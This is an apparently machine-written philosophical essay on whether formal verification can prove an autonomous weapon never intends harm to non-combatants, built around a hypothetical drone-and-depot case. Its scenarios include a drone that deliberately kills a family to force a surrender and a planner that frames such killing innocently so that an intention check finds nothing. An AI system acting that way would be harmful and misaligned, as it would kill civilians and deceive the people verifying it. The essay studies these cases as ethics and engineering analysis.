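# Can a machine be relied upon never to intend harm to non-combatants?

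## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether anyone should trust such a machine near civilians is partly a legal and partly a moral question, but the most definite-sounding answer comes from engineering. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses logic to establish what a program can and cannot do, whereas ordinary testing only samples its behaviour. Some researchers in that field hold that one can prove a robot never intends harm, even though nobody can prove it safe.

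Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, two computer scientists then at the University of Liverpool, give the simplest statement of this claim in their teaching slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*. Under the heading "How can we Trust a robot?" they list two things people want to know: that the robot is safe, and that it "never intends to harm us". They promise to show how to prove the second, and add that no one can ever prove the first. As a substitute for safety, they offer the claim that the robot always tries to be safe.

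Fisher, Dennis and Webster have a good reason for giving up on proving safety. A proof needs an exact description of its subject, and as they point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can state for certain what effect an action will have. A program's code, however, is an exact description of the program. Fisher and Dennis remark that all we can do with humans is ask them questions, whereas an engineer can in principle open up a robot's program and read what it is "thinking", which choices it has and why it picks one. The proof then consists of an automatic search through every run of the decision-making program.

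Fisher later put the point more cautiously in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (2019). He divides trustworthiness into reliability (the robot works predictably) and "beneficiality" (it is trying to help us and not to harm us), and argues that verification can give much greater confidence in both, especially beneficiality.

### Why the claim appeals to people who think about war

The machines in the slides are spacecraft, rescue robots and helpers for the elderly, not weapons. But the claim also fits war well, because the traditional rule about civilians is likewise about intentions. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) stress that the rule forbids killing non-combatants intentionally, not every act that harms them. Forbidding every such act would amount to pacifism, they argue, since no war yet fought or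 practically imagined could guarantee that no civilian would die. So a proof of safety is out of reach in war for moral and practical reasons as well as mathematical ones, while a proof about intentions looks like a proof of what the rule demands.

Lin and colleagues hope that robots would commit fewer atrocities than human soldiers because they are free of the adrenaline and stress that push people into them. Their standard is better conduct than humans manage, not ethical perfection. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that in civil aviation, the safety argument for certifying an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot means well, whereas a software pilot's intentions can be inspected. If the same were true on the battlefield, a commander could check a drone's intentions in a way that has never been possible with a soldier's.

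The word "us" in the slides does not carry over to weapons, though. A robot that helps an old man out of a chair should intend harm to nobody, but a weapon exists to harm some people, so it needs the narrower property of never intending harm to people *of a certain kind*. That property is meaningless unless the machine sorts people into kinds, and nothing in the proof makes it sort them correctly.

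### Four terms from the law and practice of war

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the one used by diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target beforehand. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the group adopted a report with a revised characterisation on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair said shortly before the adoption that the wording depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered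 but not adopted proposals based on a system's designed purpose. Calling something an autonomous weapon therefore leaves open whether the machine has any aims and what they are.

This is still a working definition. In November 2026 the convention's member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave the experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and will decide its legal force later.

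A *non-combatant* is a person nobody may target: a civilian taking no direct part in hostilities, or a fighter who is wounded, captured or surrendering. Lin and colleagues use the word for civilians only, which is common but too narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, and it names wounded, sick and surrendering combatants alongside civilians (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). A person's status can also change in seconds. A soldier who throws down his rifle and raises his hands becomes a non-combatant while still wearing the same uniform.

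*Distinction* is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The experts' draft accordingly prohibits making civilians or civilian objects "the object of an attack". That phrase concerns where an attack is directed, which sounds much like intention. But the same draft places the obligations of the law of war on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and expressly not on machines, so a drone cannot break the rule, though the people who built, bought or sent it can.

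*Proportionality* is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. It applies to attacks that have already passed the test of distinction, and it does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. In the robotics literature, Lin and colleagues use the word for the older just-war principle that one should use no more force than the goal requires. In their example, an army may use artillery to drive the enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon. An attack that uses the smallest bomb able to destroy its target could satisfy that principle and still be disproportionate in the legal sense if the target has little value and stands next to a school.

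### The depot case

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to destroy a munitions depot beside a house where a family lives. The commander leaves the rest to the drone's software, which chooses when to strike, which munition to use and where to aim, and may fire on guards who stand in the way.

In variant A, the software works out that the garrison will surrender if the family dies, so the drone fires on the house. This is *intended harm*, harm that an agent aims at as its end or as a means to its end. The deaths are a step in the drone's plan, and the plan would fail if the house were empty. A drone can intend harm in this sense without being cruel, unlike the "vindictive" robot that Fisher, Dennis and Webster worry about.

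In variant B, the drone strikes the depot after calculating that the blast will collapse the house with the family inside. This is *foreseen harm*, which the agent expects its action to cause but does not aim at. The plan would work just as well if the house were empty.

In variant C, the family is carrying boxes across the yard at dusk. The drone's recognition software labels them as guards, and the drone shoots them. This is *accidental harm*, which the agent neither aims at nor expects. The drone fired on purpose and hit the people it was aiming at, but it did not aim to harm non-combatants, because according to its data there were none in the yard. A weapon can therefore cause accidental harm even when it hits its intended target, whereas accidents with a helper robot are usually collisions.

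The family dies in all three variants, but how many of them the claim rules out depends on which version of the claim is used. The slide's version is that the robot will never *intend* harm. In the ordinary, narrow sense of "intend", this rules out only variant A. The 2013 article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster describes a broader property, that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it *believes* will lead to a bad situation. If the programmers have listed the death of a non-combatant as a bad situation, this property also rules out variant B.

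| Variant | What the drone expects | Why the family dies | A drone that never intends harm to non-combatants | A drone that never chooses what it believes will harm them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intended harm | The family will die | Their deaths are meant to force a surrender | Would not do this | Would not do this |
| B: foreseen harm | The family will die | The blast from the depot reaches the house | Could do this | Would not do this |
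| C: accidental harm | Guards will die | The drone mistook the family for guards | Could do this | Could do this |

The broader property may be too strong for an army to accept. The law permits attacks like variant B when the expected deaths are not excessive, and a drone with the broader property would refuse all of them. The doctrine of double effect addresses whether the distinction between A and B is as important as lawyers and philosophers take it to be. It holds that foreseen harm can be permissible, under set conditions, where the same harm would not be if it were intended.

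Neither version rules out Variant C, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster openly acknowledge this limit. They want to be sure that anything unsafe happens because the agent's picture of its surroundings was inadequate, not because the agent knew of the danger and went ahead. They call an agent whose beliefs were merely inaccurate "innocent", which may be a fair judgement of the drone but does not help the family.

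### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The sentence "this machine will never intend harm to non-combatants" combines several questions, and readers can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all of them.

The claim is true but worthless if a machine cannot intend anything. A landmine, for example, never intends harm to the child who steps on it. The absence of an intention is reassuring only if the machine could have had one, so that variant A describes a real way for its software to go wrong. Engineers usually ask only for a *functional intention*, a state that plays the role of an intention in producing behaviour, whether or not anything is felt or understood. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), which Fisher co-wrote, presents this way of speaking as a choice. Many systems can be viewed as rational agents, and the paper views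 them that way only when doing so has some benefit.

Someone still has to identify the machine's intention. This is easy for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program whose beliefs, goals and current intentions are written as explicit, readable data. Fisher and Dennis have BDI agents in mind, and they note in the same slides that systems run by neural networks can also act autonomously, but that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction: establishing what a BDI agent intended is straightforward, but if nobody has modelled an agent's internal reasoning, an investigator can only claim that it "shows evidence of intending something". The proof promised in the slides therefore applies only to robots built as BDI agents.

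Even in readable code, the searcher has to know what to look for. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) considers the rule "never kill a human" and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the machine can always tell humans from other things. The rule still depends on what counts as killing. A list of the ways to kill someone can never be complete, and rewriting the rule as "do not be the cause of a human's death" only shifts the difficulty to defining "cause". In the depot case, the programmers might list shooting and bombing people as harms but not think of burying them under a wall. The drone could then pass a check for the broader property and still carry out variant B, because nothing in its data would mark the collapse of the house as a harm.

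The machine's beliefs may also be false. Fisher, Dennis and Webster separate the question of whether an autonomous system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from the question of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article addresses the first. In one of their examples, a robot searching rubble for earthquake survivors may leave once it believes the area is empty. If its sensors miss someone under the debris, Fisher et al. do not count this as an error in the system, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. Separating the questions this way seems reasonable for a rescue robot, which did not put the survivor under the rubble. But an armed drone that makes the same kind of mistake kills someone itself, because its false belief led it to attack.

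The remaining terms are "never" and "relied upon". Checking every possible run of a program supports the word "never", but only for the version the engineers checked and under the assumptions they made. Machines do not stay in that condition in war. Lin and colleagues list the capture and hacking of military robots among their worries, and the ICRC expects that armed groups may acquire weapons of this kind and modify them. A commander relies on the whole drone, including its cameras and recognition software, and so, in a different way, do the people in the house. Fisher ends his 2019 slides by tentatively suggesting that people should never fully rely on any component that nobody has formally verified. By that standard, a proof about the drone's decision-making would justify relying on its decision-making, but not on the component that mistook the family for guards, which would need its own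 proof.

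## Why ethics separates intended from foreseen harm

A drone that never intends harm to non-combatants, in the narrow sense of "intend", would not kill the family to force a surrender (variant A), but it might still blow up the depot knowing that the family would die (variant B). The value of a promise that a drone will never intend such harm depends on whether the difference between the variants matters morally. The standard argument that it does is the doctrine of double effect.

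The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life, does not intend the killing, and uses no more violence than he needs. Catholic theologians later developed this into a general test. Just war theorists adopted it because they had to permit some killing of civilians, but not all of it, to avoid the pacifism that Lin and colleagues warn of. McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) describes the same difficulty for critics of the doctrine. Terrorists kill innocent people, and so do soldiers who attack military targets for a just cause. Anyone who stops appealing to intention must become a pacifist, accept terrorism, or find some other way to tell the two apart.

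### The four conditions

Lists of the conditions differ a little. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives four for war, and the depot case tests each of them.

| Condition | Variant A: kill the family to force a surrender | Variant B: destroy the depot, knowing the house will collapse |
|---|---|---|
| The act is a legitimate act of war | Fails: a family's house is not a military target | Passes: a munitions depot is one |
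| The direct effect is morally acceptable | Fails: the direct effect is the family's death | Passes: the direct effect is the loss of the munitions |
| The agent aims only at the acceptable effect, and the harm is neither its end nor its means | Fails: the deaths are the means | Passes: the plan would work with the house empty |
| The good effect is good enough to make up for the harm | May pass: a surrender could save many lives | Depends on what the depot is worth |

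Variant A may well do better than variant B on the last condition. If the garrison surrenders, nobody else dies, whereas blowing up the depot could kill the guards as well as the family. The doctrine still forbids variant A, so it clearly depends on more than the number of deaths.

Variant C, where the drone mistakes the family for guards, hardly fits the test, because the drone foresees no harm to civilians. McMahan draws a more useful distinction here. An act can be permissible in relation to the agent's beliefs, its evidence, or the facts. Shooting the family is permissible in relation to the drone's beliefs but not in relation to the facts. Whether it is permissible in relation to the evidence depends on how much the drone's cameras could show at dusk.

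A promise never to intend harm guarantees only the third condition. (Joseph Mangan's list, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has separate conditions for ends and means, so the promise guarantees two of his.) The drone could keep its promise and still flatten the house to destroy a single crate of rifle ammunition, which fails the fourth condition, or bomb an empty school, which fails the first. A common misreading of the doctrine, according to the encyclopedia, is that lack of intention is enough by itself to excuse a harm. Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, points out that even the doctrine's strictest defenders hold agents responsible for harm they foresaw, and that permissible injuries still call for reparation.

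### Walzer's second intention

Walzer thinks the four conditions let soldiers off too easily. His example comes from the First World War memoir of Frank Richards, a British private whose unit was clearing cellars in a French village. It was safer for the soldiers to throw the bombs in first and look afterwards. Richards knew that some of the cellars held civilians, so he and another man shouted down first. At one cellar they shouted twice, but the family inside was too frightened to answer, and the two men were about to pull the pins when a young woman from the family came up the steps.

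The four conditions would have let Richards throw his bombs without shouting a warning first, because enemy soldiers were using many of the cellars and killing civilians served no purpose of his. His shout gave any Germans below the chance to come out firing. Walzer holds that we expect soldiers to take this risk, and he rewrites the third condition so that the agent must aim only at the acceptable effect and try to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible, even if doing so leaves him worse off.

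Lin and colleagues call this the principle of double intention. They report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has tried to program such rules, believes robots could satisfy it better than people do, because a robot does not have to put its own survival first.

For a machine, the second intention changes what an engineer has to show. A landmine has no aims, so it meets the original third condition as well as anything could. To meet Walzer's version, the drone needs a good aim and has to act on it. It might wait until the family has gone out, choose a smaller munition, or fly low enough to see who is in the yard even though the guards may shoot it down. An engineer therefore has to find a good aim in the program and show that it affects what the drone does. Finding no bad aims is not enough. The other half of Fisher and Dennis's slide, the claim that the robot always tries to be safe, is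 closer to Walzer's requirement than their better-known promise about intentions.

Trying to spare non-combatants also takes local knowledge. Lin and colleagues suggest attacking a military base late at night, when the fewest cooks and janitors are there. Late at night would be the worst time to attack the depot, because the family next door would be asleep at home.

Arkin is probably right that a drone has no fear to overcome, but if guards shoot it down, the army loses a machine and perhaps the chance to destroy the depot. Whoever decides how much risk the drone may run must accept or refuse that loss, and a commander who is short of drones may set the limit low. Walzer requires soldiers to accept risk up to roughly the point where any more would doom the operation or make the losses too heavy to repeat it. With no crew aboard, a drone can presumably run more risk before reaching that point,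 so it should have to take more care to spare the family than a piloted aircraft would, though how much more is unclear. Lin and colleagues complain that Walzer's principle does not settle how close soldiers must get to a target, or how reliable a guided weapon must be to count as due care, but a programmer would have to set some standard of care for the drone.

### The case against looking at intentions

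Many philosophers now think this approach is a mistake. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. Suppose we reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. Thomson finds this answer absurd, because the pilot asked about the raid and we have told him to decide by "looking inward".

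Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. Alfred would be gravely at fault, but that is a judgement about him, and she concludes that his intention is irrelevant to whether he may give her the drug.

Critics who deny that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm explains why terror bombing is wrong need another explanation. T. M. Scanlon offers one in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), a symposium with Jonathan Dancy. On his account, the principles of war permit deadly force only when a military objective justifies it, the attackers take enough care to spare civilians, and the expected deaths are proportionate. Civilians are not a military objective, even if killing them would shorten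 the war, so a terror raid is unjustified whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys a munitions plant and also breaks the country's morale is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. Scanlon thinks people notice the flaw in the terror bomber's reasoning and mistake it for what makes the bombing wrong. He leaves open whether intention sometimes makes an act wrong.

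Scanlon can still condemn variant A, because the drone fires on a house. He disagrees with the doctrine about a modified variant B. Suppose the same missile hits the depot at the same spot and time, but the drone's software chose the depot *because* the blast would kill the family and frighten the garrison into surrender. A defender of double effect says that this strike is wrong even if the original variant B was permissible. Scanlon says that the two strikes are either both permissible or both wrong. Moschella, who defends the doctrine, reports that another critic, Uwe Steinhoff, also sees no difference in permissibility when only the intention varies.

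Thomson thinks intentions are the wrong thing to look at when judging whether a strike is permissible. Her objection therefore applies to machines too, even though an engineer can read a program's aims while a pilot has to introspect. On her account, a proof that the drone never intends harm would show that it is free of a certain fault, if drones can have faults, but would not settle whether any given strike is permissible.

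Someone who agrees with her could still want the proof, because intentions are evidence of how an agent will behave even if they have no moral weight of their own. Gould quotes the philosopher Alison Hills, who says that an agent who intends something chooses actions by whether they contribute to it and monitors its own success. So the two drones in the modified case would behave differently if, say, the family went to market. The drone that intended only to hit the depot could fire at once, while the other would have lost its reason to fire and might wait for the family to come back.

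Dropping intention from the test has no predictable effect on how strict it is. Thomson becomes less sure that the pilot may bomb the factory. She compares the bombing to saving your own life by firing an anti-tank gun at a runaway trolley when the shot will also blow up a bystander, which she thinks nobody may do. Frances Kamm, by contrast, criticises the ban on intending harm in *Failures of Just War Theory* and considers cases in which terror bombing, even of non-combatants, is permissible.

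### What the defenders reply

McMahan agrees that people do not decide what to do by inspecting their intentions, which they usually have not formed until they decide. But a terror bomber who already has a plan may want to know whether he may drop the bombs for the reason he has in mind, and the answer is no. Likewise, Alfred may give his wife the medicine but may not give it to her in order to kill her. McMahan also points out that his opponents Thomson and Kamm both hold that killing is often worse than letting die, even though the victim dies either way. That distinction is also about the agent's relation to the death, and if it can affect what is permissible, it is hard to see why intention could not. This is a good reply to Thomson and Kamm, but it will not persuade a consequentialist, who rejects both distinctions.

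None of this explains why aiming at a death should be worse than expecting it. According to *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, an agent seeks an intended effect but merely causes a side effect. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, says more about what is wrong with seeking harm. A terror bomber harms people and also presumes that they are available for his purposes. In variant A the drone uses the family to move the garrison. In variant B it has no use for them and disregards them. Quinn thinks both kinds of harm need justifying, but using people needs more justification. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* develops a secular version of the doctrine that also treats intended harm as harder to justify than foreseen harm.

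Thomson doubts that using someone is worse than disregarding him. She imagines a workman on a subway track with a train coming. To save himself, he could pull another man out of an alcove and take his place, crush him inside it, or, if there is no alcove, shove him in front of the train to stop it. Only the shove uses the other man, but Thomson thinks the three acts are equally bad. She adds that treating a person as if he were not there is no more respectful than using him. The example counts against Quinn's view, though perhaps not decisively. In each case the workman kills an innocent man and saves only himself, and when an act is already that bad, any extra wrong in using the victim may be hard to notice.

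On Quinn's account, the special wrong in variant A lies in an offensive presumption about the family, so the drone can commit that wrong only if it can presume something. A functional intention, a state that merely plays the role of an intention, may not be enough. If it isn't, an inspector could check the drone for functional intentions without learning anything about the wrong Quinn describes. The people who built or sent the drone would have committed that wrong, if anyone did.

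McMahan imagines a commander who has rightly judged that a military facility is important enough to bomb despite the children's hospital next to it. The commander has two pilots. One means well but will probably be shot down or miss. The other almost never misses and wants to destroy the hospital to spread terror. McMahan believes the second pilot would be acting impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him. In general, McMahan thinks preventing harm matters far more than preventing wrongdoing. He would save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff rather than 100 people whom someone is about to push.

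Anyone choosing between two drones is in much the same position as the commander. So even a firm defender of the doctrine could judge a drone with a proof that it never intends harm to be a worse choice than one that lacks the proof but is better at telling families from guards. The comparison is limited, though, because the commander has already picked the target, and the pilot's motives change nothing on the ground. The depot drone chooses where to aim, and in variant A its plan leads it to fire on a house that no sensible commander would have approved as a target. In that case the commander has reason to care what the drone intends, because its intentions determine who dies.

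### Could a bomber intend only that people seem dead?

The doctrine has another problem, even if intention matters as much as its defenders think. Gould retells Jonathan Bennett's story of a philosophically sophisticated terror bomber who wants the enemy to *believe* until the war ends that he has killed many civilians. He needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only until then. He would be content if they all came back to life afterwards, so he says their actual deaths are a side effect.

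If this excuse works, the third condition forbids almost nothing. Philippa Foot answers that some descriptions are too close to separate. On her view, blowing a man up just is killing him. That seems right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not clearly resolved how close is too close. Hills defends the doctrine, yet accepts that a person can intend to blow someone up without intending to kill him.

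Quinn avoids having to decide whether the bomber intends the deaths themselves. His test is met when someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and this harms them. Bennett's bomber meets it because he needs those people in the rubble. But so does a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, which most of us admire, since he deliberately involves himself in something that kills him. Quinn can accept this because he only requires a stronger justification for such acts and does not ban them. An engineer who wants to write "never" into a specification cannot adopt his principle so easily.

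A human bomber would need ingenuity or bad faith to think up Bennett's excuse, but software could plan in those terms by default. In variant A, the drone's goal might be "the garrison surrenders", the step before it "the garrison believes the family is dead", and the chosen action "fire on the house". This plan doesn't list the family's death as an aim, so a check for any intention to kill non-combatants would find none, which would be an accurate reading of the data.

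Quinn's test suggests a better check, which would reject any plan in which something done to a non-combatant helps to achieve the goal and will also harm them. It would reject variant A under either description, provided that the program models what a missile does to people indoors, and would still allow variant B. The broader property from the 2013 article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoids the closeness problem, because the drone refuses to attack whenever it believes that non-combatants will die, whatever part their deaths play in the plan. That amounts to never intending harm in the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's sense. Gould explains that Sidgwick counted as intended every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable. But a drone with that property would also refuse the proportionate attacks that the doctrine was meant to permit.

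## Whether a machine can have intentions

The checks proposed so far all look in the drone's software for an aim, a means to it, or a belief about who will die. An old objection is that the software contains none of these, because a machine runs a program and has no intentions, good or bad. On this view, a machine never intends harm to non-combatants, and nobody needs to prove it. Whether this is right depends on what an intention is, and even if it is right, it may not be reassuring.

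### Meaning that comes from somebody else

John Searle gave the best-known argument against machine minds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

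The argument distinguishes original from borrowed meaning. A blue line on a map stands for a river because people use it that way, whereas a person's thought about the river is about the river however others interpret it. An intention needs original meaning too, since nobody can intend to destroy a depot without having the depot in mind. The drone's software contains an item that its engineers named "depot". The program would run the same way if they had named it "cell 14", so on Searle's view the item is about a depot only for the people who read it.

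One might reply that the drone, unlike the man in the room, has cameras and missiles that connect its data to a real depot. Searle answered a similar reply by saying that the camera's output would reach him in the room as more symbols, which he would also match by shape. Many philosophers think he looked for understanding in the wrong place, and that a reliable causal link between the data and the depot could supply the meaning regardless of what the man knows.

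Even if they are right, someone has to explain what makes a state inside the drone about non-combatants rather than something that usually goes with them. If the drone's category "non-combatant" in fact picks out people without visible rifles, a rule against harming members of that category would protect the family in the house, but not a surrendering soldier with his rifle still on his back.

### Must an intention be conscious?

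Other sceptics think that only a conscious being, one with subjective experience, can intend anything. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) lists several versions of this view, including the claim that deliberating and understanding require consciousness, and argues against the view with everyday cases. Drivers press the brake without being aware of every press. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country feels nothing in believing it, though the belief leads her to pack her passport for Zurich. When someone raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention to raise it has no feeling of its own.

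These cases show that someone can have a particular intention without feeling it. They don't refute the view that only a being that is conscious some of the time can have intentions, because everyone in them is conscious some of the time. Searle held a view of this sort, on which an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

Semler's better argument draws on the leading theories of belief, which explain a belief by what it represents, by how it fits a pattern of behaviour, or by its causes and effects. Feeling has no part in any of them. Likewise, if intending something means having a plan, an agent needs only the ability to work out means to an end. Anyone who insists that intention requires consciousness should say what consciousness adds. It is obviously essential to pain, but I don't know what it would add to a plan to hit a house at six in the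 morning. The sceptics on Semler's list mostly point to understanding or emotion, which matter more to whether the planner is *responsible* than to whether it has a plan.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned this kind of scepticism into an objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue, in part, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and that a programmed machine can only follow such a list. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) answers that engineers can let a machine infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases, so nobody has to write the list.

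Their other argument, which applies however the machine gets its rules, is that anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for reasons at all. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, explains the distinction this argument needs. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason *why* he missed it, but he did not miss it *for* that reason. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act for that reason. A drone's code and sensor readings are reasons why it fires, but the sceptic denies that the drone treats anything as a reason for firing. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, restate the sceptic's view that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.

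To show why motives matter, Purves and his co-authors imagine a sociopathic soldier who neither enjoys harming people nor minds it. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes the passage at length. The soldier joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying the rules on distinction and proportionality. Purves and his co-authors argue that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine. The example is well built because his conduct is faultless, so only his motives can explain the unease.

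Dombrovszki objects that traditional just war theory does not require soldiers to have the right reasons for every act in combat, and that driverless cars sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates what accepting it could mean with a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that cannot act for moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier because he can act for moral reasons would mean accepting fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred. Purves and his co-authors say that their objection gives a strong reason against such weapons, but that much better conduct by the machines could outweigh it.

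### Intention as a commitment to a plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman asked what intentions do for people who have more to plan than they can think about at once. A commander can rationally want both to strike tonight and to wait. Once she *intends* to strike at dawn, the matter is settled unless something new comes up. Because she intends this, she must work out how to get the drone there by dawn and rule out conflicting plans, such as using the drone elsewhere that morning.

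Bratman applied this account to a pair of bombers much like the drones in variants A and B. Terror Bomber intends to kill a group of children to weaken the enemy's will. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions plant and is certain the blast will kill the children in the school beside it. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, and will reject an otherwise attractive troop movement if it would lead the enemy to evacuate them. If they move, he aims at their new location. Strategic Bomber expects the same deaths but does none of this to bring them about.

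The depot drone would differ in the same ways between variants A and B, as Hills's point about monitoring success suggests. The best argument for taking functional intentions seriously is that these differences show up in the drone's planning and flight path, and affect who dies, whether or not the drone feels or understands anything.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned much of Bratman's account into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Put loosely, an agent in their system is committed to a goal if it keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. They wanted to allow for a dental patient who expects pain from a filling but does not intend it, and so does not ask the dentist to try again if the filling turns out not to hurt. The belief-desire-intention agents that Fisher and Dennis verify belong to the same tradition.

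In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley expects future military robots to form and revise their own representations of the world and of what to pursue in it. He argues that human behaviour is too inventive for a fixed set of rules, so a useful robot will have to learn from criticism. He proposes a state he calls "machine guilt", which would mark an action as wrong, record how wrong it was, and cause the robot to revise its representation of what to do. He does not think this would require pain, and suggests engineers could leave out the mechanisms that produce it. He admits such robots are a long way off.

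He then discusses Robert Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. The aircraft may have failed to detect that all of them were surrendering. Or it may have detected this and aimed at them anyway, because friendly troops had recently taken heavy losses when another surrender turned out to be a trick. The outcome is the same, but the first problem calls for better sensors or recognition software, while the second requires engineers to change the aircraft's goals or what it infers from a single trick. A sceptic who refuses to describe this difference in terms of intentions will need some other way to describe it.

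This shows that a functional intention is worth looking for if the purpose is to protect people. It does not refute Searle, who could say that the aircraft behaves only *as if* it had intentions.

### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought there was no further fact to argue about. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) illustrates them with cars. Someone taking the physical stance works from the chemistry of burning petrol. Someone taking the design stance predicts that pressing the pedal will make the car speed up, because its makers built it that way. Someone taking the intentional stance explains a self-driving car's indicator by saying that the car "wants" to change lanes. Stuart and Kneer describe the intentional stance as less accurate but much easier.

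Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations, because having them requires nothing more. He also challenged the contrast between original and borrowed meaning, using the example of a man who builds a robot to keep him safe while he sleeps for centuries in a freezer. The robot's purposes come from the man, but human purposes also have an outside source, since natural selection produced them without anyone's understanding them. Dennett concluded that if a purpose has to originate in its owner to be genuine, human purposes are not genuine either.

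Someone can intend to pursue a goal that someone else gave them. A soldier who takes a hill because his captain told him to still intends to take it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) holds that the machines in these weapons are not morally autonomous, because they "inherit their goals from us". This may be a good reason not to blame the machines. It is also a common reason for dismissing the question of their intentions, but it does not show that the goals are not theirs in any useful sense.

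On Dennett's view, a landmine differs from the depot drone in how much we can predict by attributing intentions to it. Saying that a mine wants to kill whoever steps on it predicts nothing that we could not predict from its design, in which pressure closes a switch. Knowing that the drone in variant A aims to bring about a surrender by killing the family lets us predict much more, for instance that it will leave them alone if the garrison surrenders first. The difference is one of degree, so for some machines between mines and drones, the question of whether they have intentions will have no sharp answer.

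If Dennett is right, an intention belongs to the pattern of a system's behaviour and need not be contained in any single item of data, which in one way makes it harder to prove that a program never intends harm. Take the drone whose plan mentions only making the garrison *believe* that the family is dead. An engineer could give it, in simulation, an equally easy and convincing way to fake the deaths. If it still fires on the house, its behaviour counts against the innocent description in its plan. But a drone that has never been in a position to gain from killing a family behaves just like one that would refuse to do it, and a claim that a drone never intends harm also covers situations nobody has tested.

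### What people attribute to robots

People readily adopt the intentional stance towards robots. Stuart and Kneer tested how far they take it with a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. The remaining 513 each read one of the twelve versions, about 43 people per version, and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

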